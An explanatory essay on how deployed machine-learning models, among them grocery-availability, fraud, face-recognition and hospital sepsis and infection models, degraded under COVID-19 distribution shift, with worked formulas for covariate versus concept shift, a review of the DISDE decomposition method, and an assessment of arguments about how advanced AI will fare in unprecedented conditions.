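# What the model failures of 2020 suggest about advanced AI in unprecedented conditions

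## What happened to deployed models in 2020

A predictive model is a computer program that estimates something unknown, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent, from known facts, such as the amount and the shop. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the model until its estimates fit past cases with known outcomes, so engineers do not write the rule themselves. By 2020, banks, retailers and hospitals used such models every day. That year, the COVID-19 pandemic quickly changed how people shopped, paid, worked and fell ill, and within weeks many of the models began to give poor or unusable outputs. One event rarely changes the conditions for so many deployed models at once, which makes the episode a natural place to look for evidence of how more capable AI systems will behave in conditions unlike anything in their training.

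### What a model's measured accuracy covers

Before developers deploy a model, they test it on cases that they held back from training. The result estimates the model's average error, but only for cases of the kind they collected. Write $x$ for the inputs, $y$ for the outcome, $f(x)$ for the model's estimate and $\ell(f(x), y)$ for the loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. Suppose the development data come from a probability distribution $P$ over pairs $(x, y)$, and the cases the model meets in use come from a distribution $Q$. The developers measure the expected loss under $P$, while the users live with the expected loss under $Q$:

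$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x), y)], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The two losses are equal if $P$ and $Q$ are the same, but otherwise a good value for $R_P$ guarantees nothing about $R_Q$. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) explains that a hospital model's score on past records approximates its performance on future patients only if both sets of data come from the same distribution.

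Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift. A distribution over pairs combines how often each input occurs, $p(x)$, with how outcomes depend on inputs, $p(y \mid x)$. In covariate shift, only $p(x)$ changes. Online purchases made up a larger share of card payments in spring 2020, which would have been covariate shift if each kind of payment had stayed exactly as likely to be fraudulent as before. In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. On a given weekday in January 2020, a given supermarket almost certainly had toilet paper on the shelf, but by late March it quite possibly had none, so the chance of finding it in stock had changed for the same product, supermarket and weekday.

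A little algebra separates the two effects. Let $L_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ when outcomes follow the old relation, and $L_Q(x)$ its average loss when they follow the new one. Then

$$R_Q - R_P = \sum_x [q(x) - p(x)]\,L_P(x) \;+\; \sum_x q(x)\,[L_Q(x) - L_P(x)]$$

where the first sum is the cost of the changed mix of inputs and the second the cost of the changed relation. Either sum can be negative. If conditions move the mix towards cases on which the model was already accurate, its average loss falls.

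Testing cannot cover an input that hardly ever occurs under $P$, because developers have no data from which to estimate $L_P(x)$. Such an input is out-of-distribution. *This is not a drill* (Kahn, 2020) reports a clear example from Ocado, a British online grocer. Traffic to its website rose to four times the previous peak in the company's 20-year history. Its security software, which uses machine learning to spot abnormal behaviour, classified the surge as a cyberattack and moved to block the customers, until human operations managers stepped in.

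Users often need a probability as well as a best guess. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it gives each of a thousand grocery items a 90% chance of being in stock and about 900 are, it is well calibrated at that level. If panic buying leaves only 600 in stock, it is badly overconfident. A model can be overconfident and still correctly rank items from most to least likely to be in stock.

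Most of the models that made news in 2020 were narrow models, each fitted to one prediction task on data from that task. A general model, also called a foundation model, is pretrained on broad data and then applied to many tasks. For example, a single language model might summarise a lockdown order and also sort patients' messages about their symptoms. Using a model zero-shot means applying it to a new task or data series without further training on it, such as giving a general forecasting model a county's daily COVID-19 admissions and asking for next week's. A general model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, so a model with a cutoff in mid-2019 would have had no data on COVID-19. Facebook's translation systems had much the same problem. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) quotes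 Joelle Pineau, who helped lead the company's AI research, as saying at an event, "A machine-translation system did not have these terms before."

### Shops and card payments in spring 2020

Heaven's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* reports that in less than a week at the end of February, pandemic goods filled the top ten Amazon search terms in several countries, replacing phone chargers and Lego.

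The best-documented case is Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company. Customers order in an app, and a paid shopper collects the items from an ordinary store. Because Instacart can't see what is on the store's shelves, it uses a model to estimate the probability that the shopper will find each item. The model is trained on shoppers' "found" and "not found" marks. When the probability is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), published in June, reported that the metric engineers used to judge the model fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March.

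The engineers cut the model's training data from several weeks to at most ten days. The shorter window gave them fewer observations of each item, but in April 2020 most observations in a longer window described conditions that no longer held. They also rescored items every hour instead of every three and retuned the model's settings. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%, still below its earlier level. Instacart's chief technology officer gave VentureBeat slightly different figures for these changes, saying the company cut the window from 30 days to one week, and in some cases to three days, and scored items every hour instead of every two.

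The fall to 61% probably overstates how much the model itself contributed to the problem. Vanian describes the metric as measuring how many items shoppers find at a store, and the technology chief spoke of a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found. Such a rate falls when shelves empty as well as when predictions get worse. But the model's predictions did get worse. Instacart later wrote that the architecture of the time "struggled to keep pace", that the gap between predicted and actual availability widened, and that cancellations for out-of-stock items spiked. Its engineers have since added adjustable thresholds for how probable an item must be before the app offers it, so staff can respond at once, before the model has adapted. They have seen smaller spikes of the same kind during local floods and the baby formula shortage.

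At the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, people did more of the work. A model there recommends garments to stylists, who make the final choice. Sales of leggings and similar clothes rose 350% in one quarter, Pressman reported, and the stylists had to anticipate tastes that the model had missed.

Many fraud detection tools look for departures from a customer's habits, which made them vulnerable in 2020. Visa's *How fraud is shifting and how to respond*, a consulting paper from that year, said that almost all spending during the crisis was out of pattern, so false alarms were bound to spike. Criminals also used the surge in online payments as cover for testing stolen card numbers, which made real fraud harder to detect.

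Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021) describes a new American Express model of more than 1,000 decision trees, each built from questions such as whether the cardholder has used this shop in the past six months. The model outputs one probability of fraud, and the company declines the card if that probability exceeds a threshold. The team planned to finish the rollout by March 2020, but lockdown spending set off new alerts, and many of the new model's assumptions no longer made sense. The modelling team chose to overhaul it, while fraud managers added manual overrides for types of payment that the older model would probably have flagged. A build that should have taken about three months took nearly a year, and the new model didn't reach all 112 million cards until January 2021. The article gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how many honest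 customers had their cards declined.

Not everyone reported trouble. Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, wrote that it did not have to adjust its models, because lockdown behaviour was mostly a lower volume of behaviour the models had already learned. Feedzai has an obvious interest in that conclusion, as Visa has in selling advice, but the argument is reasonable. If a lockdown mainly removes kinds of payment and adds few new ones, the remaining inputs are well represented in the training data. Whether this held would have depended on the bank and its customers. Heaven's interviewees were similarly split. One consultancy said that automation was "in tailspin", while others were watching systems that just about held up, and correcting them by hand when necessary.

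The nearest thing to a count comes from a Bank of England survey in August 2020. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report that around 35% of the banks surveyed said their machine-learning models performed worse. They attribute this to both kinds of shift, which they call data drift and concept drift, and note that traditional models also needed recalibration. The sample was 26 banks, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), so 35% is about nine banks. The 26 banks held most of the sector's assets, but the survey counted banks rather than models and recorded the harm only as small or large.

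### Faces behind masks

Press accounts of retail and fraud models rarely include a controlled comparison. Face recognition has one because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already ran a standing test of commercial and academic algorithms and could rerun it with masks. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), published in July, tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. The task was verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. One photograph came from an application for immigration benefits and the other from a border crossing, and the researchers digitally added a mask to the border-crossing photograph. They set each algorithm's threshold to accept no more than one impostor in 100,000, then counted how often it rejected the right person.

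Recognizing masked faces is close to a case of pure covariate shift. A mask hides around 70% of the face without changing who the person is, and most developers had built their algorithms for uncovered faces.

| Share of genuine pairs rejected | Submitted before mid-March 2020 | Submitted later in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate algorithms, no mask | about 0.3% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Most accurate algorithms, masked | about 5% | 2.4–5% |
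| Some algorithms with under 1% error unmasked, masked | 20–50% | 10–40% |
| Median algorithm, increase with a mask at typical height | about 25-fold | about 20-fold |

The third row matters most for the wider question because algorithms that were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs differed widely on masked faces. Slides from NIST (2020) compare two of them. With masks, one algorithm's error rate rose from 0.4% to 2.4%, while the other's rose from 1% to 43%. A buyer could not have told from the unmasked scores which one would do so much worse.

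The right-hand column comes from a November update, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), which added 65 newer algorithms. NIST did not know which of these their developers had designed with masks in mind, so they may not all be retrained versions. The median error on masked faces fell by about a quarter, and a few developers cut theirs by as much as a factor of ten. Even so, the best algorithms were only about as accurate on masked faces as the best algorithms of mid-2017 had been on unmasked ones.

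With a mask on only one photograph, false acceptances mostly became slightly rarer, so the failure showed up as legitimate travellers stuck at gates. Most algorithms accepted impostors 10 to 100 times as often when both photographs had masks, and those errors are harder to notice because impostors have no reason to report them. These figures come from tests with masks drawn onto the photographs in uniform colours and fitted neatly to each face. Real masks fit less well and can upset a camera's exposure or focus, so the rates at real borders may have differed.

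### An infection model that did slightly better

From July 2020 to June 2021, Ötles and colleagues ran a model live at the University of Michigan's hospital to estimate each patient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterial gut infection that spreads in hospitals. It was a logistic regression, a simple kind of statistical model, with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs such as drugs given and wards visited. They had trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017, and they did not show its scores to clinical staff during the live run.

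The study's main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who gets the infection above one who does not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.778 on records from the year before the pandemic and 0.767 in live use during the pandemic year, a small drop well within the statistical noise. The researchers then extracted the pandemic year's data again, through the slower and cleaner database they had used for development, and the model scored 0.783. The passage of time, pandemic included, had therefore if anything raised the score by 0.005, while the live data feed had lowered it by 0.016.

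The "year before" already contained the first months of the pandemic, so the paper also compares 2019 with 2020 month by month. Scores were generally a little higher during the pandemic, apart from April, when there were few cases. The paper suggests that the task had become simpler because extra precautions against contact probably prevented infections that patients would have caught on the ward. A larger share of the remaining cases would then have been recurrences or infections that patients already had on arrival. These are easier to predict because a model only has to identify who is susceptible, whereas for ward infections it must also identify who will be exposed. This shift towards easier cases would make the first sum in the formula above negative. The paper does not test this explanation, which concerns one model in one hospital with 188 infections in the live year.

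The model's calibration worsened, and nearly all of the decline came from the change in period. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, rose from 0.163 to 0.189 (lower is better). But calibration was already poor before the change. The model's outputs were useful for ranking patients but had never worked as literal probabilities. Fewer than 1% of stays ended in infection, so assigning every patient the average risk would have scored about 0.007.

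The mild shift in the model's inputs also helped. Although the pandemic transformed the hospital, only 116 of the 8,070 inputs changed significantly in frequency between the two years.

### Which failures entered the record

Almost every case from 2020 reached the public because somebody noticed a problem. Instacart's customers did not get the eggs they ordered, and Ocado's managers saw that their own shoppers were about to be locked out. Several accounts come from executives who explained at an event or in an interview how their company had coped. Failures in hospitals also became public. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) lists a sepsis alert used at dozens of American hospitals among the algorithms that misfired.

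Such a record leaves out two groups of models. The first is models that kept working, which gave reporters nothing to write about. The Michigan result is known only because researchers had set out to measure live performance for other reasons. The second is models whose errors rose without visibly changing anything their operators monitored, which is what silent shift means. Omitting the first group makes 2020 look worse than it was, while omitting the second makes it look better, and we can't tell which effect is larger. Calculating the share of models that broke would have required a list of those in use in January 2020, with error rates before and after, and neither the reporters nor the Bank of England started from one.

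## The argument from 2020 to advanced AI

Commentators drew general lessons from the failures almost at once. In May 2020 Hollister argued in *Here's how to check in on your AI system* that they happened because AI systems "do not handle novel situations well", a well-known and ongoing weakness that the pandemic had highlighted. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in an article on robustness that in each of its cases a previously reliable signal had become unreliable, and that machine-learning systems handle such changes badly and often fail even to detect them. That article was about the systems of the time, but in a later CSET brief, *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) extended the concern to "even the most advanced" AI tools. They expected accidents to do more harm as AI spread into power plants, hospitals and weapons.

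Put together, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Models failed in 2020 because conditions left their training data.
2. Advanced AI also learns from a finite past.
3. Advanced AI will meet conditions outside that past.
4. So advanced AI will fail there too.

Each step sounds close to obvious, and each has a problem.

### Objections to the four steps

Bad results in April 2020 don't establish that changed conditions caused the failures, because software also breaks for ordinary reasons. At Michigan, the live data feed harmed the infection model's ranking more than the pandemic did. Ötles and colleagues found that the feed had failed to run on 10 of 356 days. The live feed and the slower database led to very different risk scores for 46 hospital stays, 41 of which included many days of outage. When the researchers substituted the slower database's record of each patient's past medication, the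 AUROC for the first half of the study rose from 0.769 to 0.787. Without that second copy of the data, they could easily have blamed COVID-19 for the drop in performance that the feed caused.

Better evidence comes from following one unchanged model through the pandemic and checking its estimates against known outcomes. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) did this at a Munich university hospital with models that predict before an operation whether the patient will die. Without retraining, the decision-tree model had an AUROC of 0.951 on pre-pandemic patients, 0.914 in the first wave, 0.931 that summer and 0.944 in the second wave. The patients of April and May 2020 were older and sicker than usual, with more emergencies among them, and the mix then moved partly back towards normal. Changed conditions would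 produce a fall and recovery on that schedule. But only 22 patients in the first-wave group died, and the confidence interval for 0.914 runs from 0.871 to 0.957, which includes the pre-pandemic score. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* reports that every type of model built for the study with an automated toolkit, again to predict deaths after surgery, got significantly worse under pandemic conditions. The claim that changed conditions caused the failures therefore has decent support for some models, while others, such as the Michigan infection model, hardly failed.

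Advanced AI learns from a finite past, but so do people. If that were enough to make a system fail in new conditions, human experts would fail too. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) does cite COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis as events that groups of humans handled badly. But learners differ in how much their past covers, which may favour general models over narrow ones, and in how quickly they learn from new experience.

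The 2020 record on how quickly models learn is mixed. CSET thinks machine learning works best where new data arrive continuously and no single decision carries high stakes. Instacart's stock model fits that description, and it had recovered most of its lost accuracy by June. Hollister was less hopeful about large changes, because a model needs a lot of new data to learn new rules, and more data won't help if its inputs omit the factor that now matters.

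Retraining can also make a model worse. In Munich, the researchers built a second set of models that included first-wave patients, who made up about 2% of the training data. On patients from the following summer, the updated tree model scored 0.907 against 0.931 for the old one, and an updated neural network scored 0.747 against 0.907. Andonov and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't retrain too early on changes that may be temporary. The warning is sensible, but the neural network's result is weaker evidence for it than the size of the drop suggests. The updated network was already worse on held-out patients from its own training period (0.877 against 0.942), and a 2% change in the data can hardly explain that, so the training run may have gone badly. To settle how much it matters that past data is finite, researchers would need to measure how much new data an advanced system needs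 to regain its accuracy after a change, and compare the system with experts who have the same information.

Two papers argue that AI will meet conditions outside its past, and both appeal to "black swans", rare events with severe consequences. *Safety Cases* (2024), which covers how developers could justify claiming that an AI system is safe, points out that a system meets far more inputs in use than in testing. If a system goes badly wrong on one input in a million, a test with 100,000 inputs has about a 10% chance of including one of these, while a billion uses would include about a thousand. This is a good argument, but it doesn't depend on changed conditions, because testing would still miss the rarest failures if $P$ and $Q$ were identical.

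*Position* (2025), a paper in favour of an "antifragile" approach to AI safety, presents a theorem about an agent that plans using its own model of the world and wrongly treats some disastrous states as impossible. Except in trivial worlds, such as those with only two states or a single time step, the plan's real value differs from the value the agent expects, and further training on familiar data doesn't close the gap. The proof depends on the agent continuing to discount those states. The paper notes that the gap shrinks if the agent corrects its model. People disagree about whether advanced systems will correct theirs in time, and the theorem can't settle that because its proof assumes the error persists.

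Every day falls outside the training data in some way, but most of the differences are harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues give examples of harmful ones, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down or a pedestrian wearing a shirt with a stop sign printed on it. A self-driving car that treats these as ordinary stop signs makes a mistake. A new model of car parked beside a stop sign is just as unfamiliar, but it doesn't change how the self-driving car should respond. A count of unfamiliar inputs is therefore little help by itself in predicting errors. Error rates for each kind of unfamiliarity would be more useful.

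Even if the earlier steps are right, the conclusion doesn't follow. They show only that good test results guarantee nothing in new conditions, not that a system will do worse there. Hollister and CSET both accepted that some models would keep working when conditions changed. Engineers can also make failures less harmful. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, an intensive care model that marks unfamiliar cases as indeterminate instead of making a prediction. *Safety Cases* borrows the idea of fault tolerance from engineering: a car with an independent brake on each wheel can still stop when one brake fails. This protection depends on components failing independently, but a pandemic is the kind of event that affects all of them at once.

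Arnold and Toner write that future AI "may be less accident-prone, but there is no guarantee". The 2020 evidence supports a conclusion about that strong. Developers can't be sure how a system will perform in conditions they couldn't test, and some unknown share of systems will do badly there. Error rates for newer systems on events that happened after their training would help to estimate that share, along with a record of whether each system indicated that its output might be unreliable.

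### Was 2020 an easy case?

A stronger version of the argument treats 2020 as a mild preview. Hendrycks and colleagues expect future systems to work in broader, more closely connected environments with more feedback loops, and therefore to face more extreme events than today's. Since even groups of humans struggled with COVID-19, they want AI systems to be more robust than humans. *Distribution shifts and the importance of AI safety*, a forum post, goes further in arguing that distribution shift alone can justify concern about existential risk from AI. That concern is mainly about which aims a trained system carries into new conditions, and the forecasting failures of 2020 had little to do with that.

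A more modest reason to call 2020 easy comes from medicine. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) describes a hospital model's trouble in spring 2020 as "an extreme example" and notes that many causes of shift are more subtle. For instance, a routine update to a hospital's record system can change how the software defines a variable without anyone on the ward knowing.

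However, "easy" can refer to several tasks. Operators have to notice a change, work out how it affected the model, adapt the model, and limit the damage in the meantime. Five features of the 2020 episode affected these tasks differently.

The change in 2020 was sudden, which made it hard to miss. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports a slower decline in intensive care, where a model built on patients from 2008 to 2010 was still usable, but worse, on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 admissions, it missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Staff are unlikely to notice a decline of that size when it takes most of a decade. But the suddenness of the change in 2020 also made it harder to adapt models, because engineers had no time to collect examples of the new conditions before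 they needed them.

Everyone also knew that the pandemic was the cause. A data scientist at the software company DataRobot, whom Kahn interviewed in March 2020, could tell companies in advance to suspect any model whose inputs depend on human behaviour, from shopping to electricity demand. Hollister advised them to ask people who understood the business, since they would know which assumptions no longer held. But a well-known cause is also easy to blame for any fault that appears in the same month, including a broken data feed.

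Some models in 2020 got much better feedback than others. Instacart's shoppers reported within hours whether an item was on the shelf. Forecasting COVID-19 deaths was harder, CSET explains, because each new policy changed both how many people fell ill and how many got tested, so the data shifted along with the outcome being predicted. The models that worked generally forecast only five days ahead. An AI system advising on a ten-year investment, for example, would get almost no feedback on the timescale Instacart's engineers worked on.

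Many systems failed at once, which drew attention from newspapers and regulators that an isolated failure would not have. But the same emergency stretched the staff who would have taken over from the models. Most of the affected systems were different models disrupted by a common cause. Arnold and Toner warn about a more concentrated risk, in which many organisations use the same model and a single flaw affects all of them.

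Finally, in most of the known cases a person could step in, as at Ocado and American Express. CSET's example of a hacked Twitter account shows how important this is. In April 2013 Syrian hackers used the Associated Press account to announce explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index lost $136 billion in value and regained it three minutes later. CSET suspects that automated analysis, which rated the message as reliable, helped cause the fall. The onset was sudden, the cause soon became public and feedback came within minutes, but three minutes is very little time for a person to understand the problem and intervene.

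The claim that 2020 was easy is most convincing for noticing the problem and limiting the damage, and much less convincing for adaptation. It is also doubtful for diagnosis, because one case had all the advantages and is still unresolved.

### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic medical records, sells a model that warns hospital staff about it. Piatek explains in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the model's score, from 0 to 100, is meant as the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis within six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital set the alert threshold at 6. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, 94 out of 100 alerts at that score would concern patients who did not develop sepsis in that time.

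In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts in four health systems before and after the first COVID-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day, so each daily count is the number of patients who triggered an alert.

| Week starting, in days from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients triggering an alert |
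|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the weeks starting at day −21 and day 21, the share of patients triggering alerts more than doubled, from 9% to 21%. Part of that is arithmetic. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and 3,525 fewer patients were in the beds. Suppose that none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert. The old number of alerts, spread over the patients who remained, would then have given

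$$\frac{953}{6{,}634} \approx 14\%$$

so the missing patients can explain at most about 5 of the roughly 11 percentage points. The other 6 points come from 410 additional alerts a day. This is the most generous assumption for the missing-patients explanation. If those patients would have triggered alerts at the old 9% rate, their absence would have left the share unchanged, and the remaining patients produced about 740 more alerts a day than one would expect.

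The weekly figures suggest that the two effects came one after the other. In the week starting on day 7, the number of patients had already dropped by about 1,600, yet there were slightly fewer alerts than before the pandemic. From day 14 to day 35, the number of patients fell by only 5%, while alerts rose by 44%.

Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation. Conditions for noticing and stopping the problem were close to ideal. The change was sudden and its cause was publicly known, bedside staff gave feedback, the same model was causing problems elsewhere, and the hospital had a committee with the authority to switch it off.

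The additional alerts may have been correct. Patients who come in for planned surgery are healthier than most, and those who remained were sicker; more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed transfer to intensive care or died. In that case this was covariate shift, and the model worked correctly. Alternatively, COVID-19 may have produced fevers and other signs that the model had learned to associate with bacterial sepsis, so the same readings no longer indicated the same illness. That would be concept shift, and many of the alerts would have been false. Finlayson and colleagues state the second explanation as fact, writing of "spurious alerting" and a changed relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis.

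But the later count of alerts doesn't test it, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Karandeep Singh, who headed Michigan's committee on clinical AI, is an author of both papers. By the time the count came out, Singh was offering both explanations, and told Piatek that the pandemic had probably affected many models "in ways we don't yet fully understand". Wong and colleagues also suggest that an alert could be right about the danger and still prompt the wrong treatment, because hospitals designed their responses to sepsis alerts mainly around bacterial infection.

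The pause was reasonable on any of these interpretations, since overworked nurses can't act on a flood of alerts even if every one is accurate. But noticing that something has changed isn't enough for the hospital to decide whether to retrain the model, raise the threshold or hire more nurses.

The Epic model had already performed poorly before the pandemic. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a review for clinicians, cites an outside test in which the model scored an AUROC of only 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* presents this result as dataset shift linked to the pandemic, but it also says the data came from 2018 and 2019, so COVID-19 can't have caused the errors. Anyone who first measured the model's accuracy in April 2020 would have found a poor score and could have wrongly blamed the pandemic.

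Epic has since released a new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for it at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flags have sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, so the improvements had not reached their patients. Arnold and Toner had predicted something like this in 2021, when they wrote that the models of 2020 could stay in use for decades.

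### Dividing a drop between covariate and concept shift

With the right data, a hospital could estimate how much of a drop in a model's performance came from each of the two kinds of shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a method for doing this, called DISDE (for "distribution shift decomposition").

The simple formula for the two costs needs the old loss $L_P(x)$ even on inputs that never occurred under the old conditions. DISDE instead compares the old and new relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both periods. It does so through a shared distribution $S$, with

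$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

which is large only where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ both are. The change in loss then splits into three terms:

$$R_Q - R_P = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[L_P]}_{\text{familiar but harder inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q - L_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]}_{\text{new or rare inputs}}$$

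The middle term is the drop in performance due to concept shift, and the two outer terms are drops due to covariate shift. One outer term grows when the new conditions bring more of the cases that were already difficult for the model, and the other grows when they bring cases that were rare or absent in its training data.

Analysts can't draw cases from $S$ directly, so they reweight the real ones. They train a second model to estimate, from the inputs alone, the probability that a case comes from the new period rather than the old one. If they have equally many cases from each period, they weight each old case in proportion to its estimated probability of being new, and each new case in proportion to its estimated probability of being old. In the sepsis example, a patient recovering from a planned knee operation would almost certainly date from before the pandemic, and so would get much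 less weight than a patient with pneumonia, who could come from either period. The weighted average losses estimate $\mathbb{E}_S[L_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]$, and the remaining quantities follow by subtraction.

Cai and colleagues tested this on problems where they knew the answer. In one, they trained a model to predict from census data whether people in West Virginia had a job, but withheld education from its inputs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. DISDE attributed 6.29 points of the drop to concept shift, 0.78 to familiar but harder inputs and 1.35 to new or rare ones. People with identical inputs had different chances of employment in the two states because the inputs left out education. When the researchers added it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. This is a small example of Hollister's missing factor, and it suggests that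 a COVID-19 test result might have been a useful input for the sepsis model.

When a model was trained only on people aged 25 or under and tested on the whole population, 17.21 points of the drop in performance were attributed to new or rare inputs and almost none to the other terms. This fault needed a different remedy, and training on people of all ages helped.

Another experiment, with satellite images, shows that a fix chosen before engineers know why a model loses accuracy can reduce one source of loss while increasing another. A standard technique trains a neural network to represent old and new images so that they are hard to tell apart. It cut the loss of accuracy from covariate shift from about 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss from concept shift rose from almost nothing to 5.3 points, and the network did no better overall on new images than an ordinary one.

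To apply DISDE to the sepsis alerts, a hospital would need each patient's inputs and model scores from both periods, and a record of who actually developed sepsis. Wong and colleagues' alert counts do not include that outcome, and it is hard to establish. The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues identifies sepsis partly by whether a doctor ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. In spring 2020 a doctor might have ordered both for a COVID-19 patient as a precaution, and the records would then show a suspected bacterial infection whether or not there was one. DISDE also requires a measure of error that is an average over individual cases, so the Brier score would work but the AUROC would not.

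DISDE's most important requirement is that the two periods share inputs, because it can compare the old and new relations only where they do. If they share none, the division is invalid. Most hospitals probably had enough overlap in the spring of 2020, since they still treated pneumonia, heart attacks and broken hips. The less a future emergency resembles a model's past, the fewer shared cases there will be for working out what kind of shift occurred.

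## Changes that monitoring does not notice

The Michigan hospital noticed trouble with its sepsis model because the number of alerts rose and nurses complained. The nurses would not have seen that increase if the model had flagged the usual number of patients but the wrong ones. Operators watch a deployed model through monitors, which are numbers they compute regularly and compare with a usual range, such as alerts per day or the share of predictions that came true. A shift is silent relative to a monitor if it raises the model's errors but leaves that monitor in its usual range. The same shift can be obvious on another monitor.

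A slow shift need not be silent. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, collected datasets that change gradually, including American high-school portraits from 1930 to 2013. Models trained on the older data performed 20% worse on average on the newer data, and anyone with dated, labelled examples could measure that drop. (The figure doesn't tell us how common such losses are, because the benchmark only admitted datasets with a substantial drop.)

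A shift that monitoring misses can be large. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) describes a change that occurred when Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, stopped covering inpatient consultations. The share of patients with congestive heart failure who received one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. A model trained on the previous year's data would have kept giving these patients the old, higher probability. The patients themselves need not have changed, so a monitor that tracked their ages and diagnoses could have shown nothing unusual.

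### What a monitor without outcomes cannot detect

Outcomes often arrive late, so in the meantime operators monitor the inputs and the model's outputs. Let $T$ be any statistic of $n$ independent cases computed from these. Because the model $f$ is fixed, the inputs alone determine its outputs, including its stated confidence, and so

$$T\big(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big) = g(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

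for some function $g$. Now suppose that $p(y \mid x)$ changes but the inputs keep their distribution, so $q(x) = p(x)$ for every $x$. Then $x_1,\dots,x_n$ have the same joint distribution as before, and so does $g(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. An alarm that goes off in 5% of normal weeks will go off in 5% of weeks after the change. The model's loss, meanwhile, has changed by

$$R_Q - R_P = \sum_x p(x)\,[L_Q(x) - L_P(x)]$$

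and nothing in $T$ limits how large this is. In a yes-or-no task in which every outcome flips, accuracy falls from 90% to 10% and $T$ behaves exactly as before. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same argument. It also covers comparisons between several models, since each model's output is again a function of the inputs.

Only data that depend on the outcomes can reveal such a failure. Formal labels can do this, but so can a customer's complaint about missing eggs or a cardholder's report of a payment they never made.

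Real changes usually alter the inputs too, which gives a monitor something to detect, but the alteration may not show how much harm the change has done. Suppose a clinic's model predicts illness whenever a test is positive. A fifth of patients are ill, and the test is right for 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy, so 26% of tests are positive and the model is wrong 10% of the time. One month, half the tests are positive, and the test results alone can't show which of two changes is responsible. If illness has become more common and the test works as before, half the patients are ill and the error rate is still 10%. If the clinic is instead seeing more people who test positive, and a positive test still means a 69% chance of illness, the error rate has risen to about 17%.

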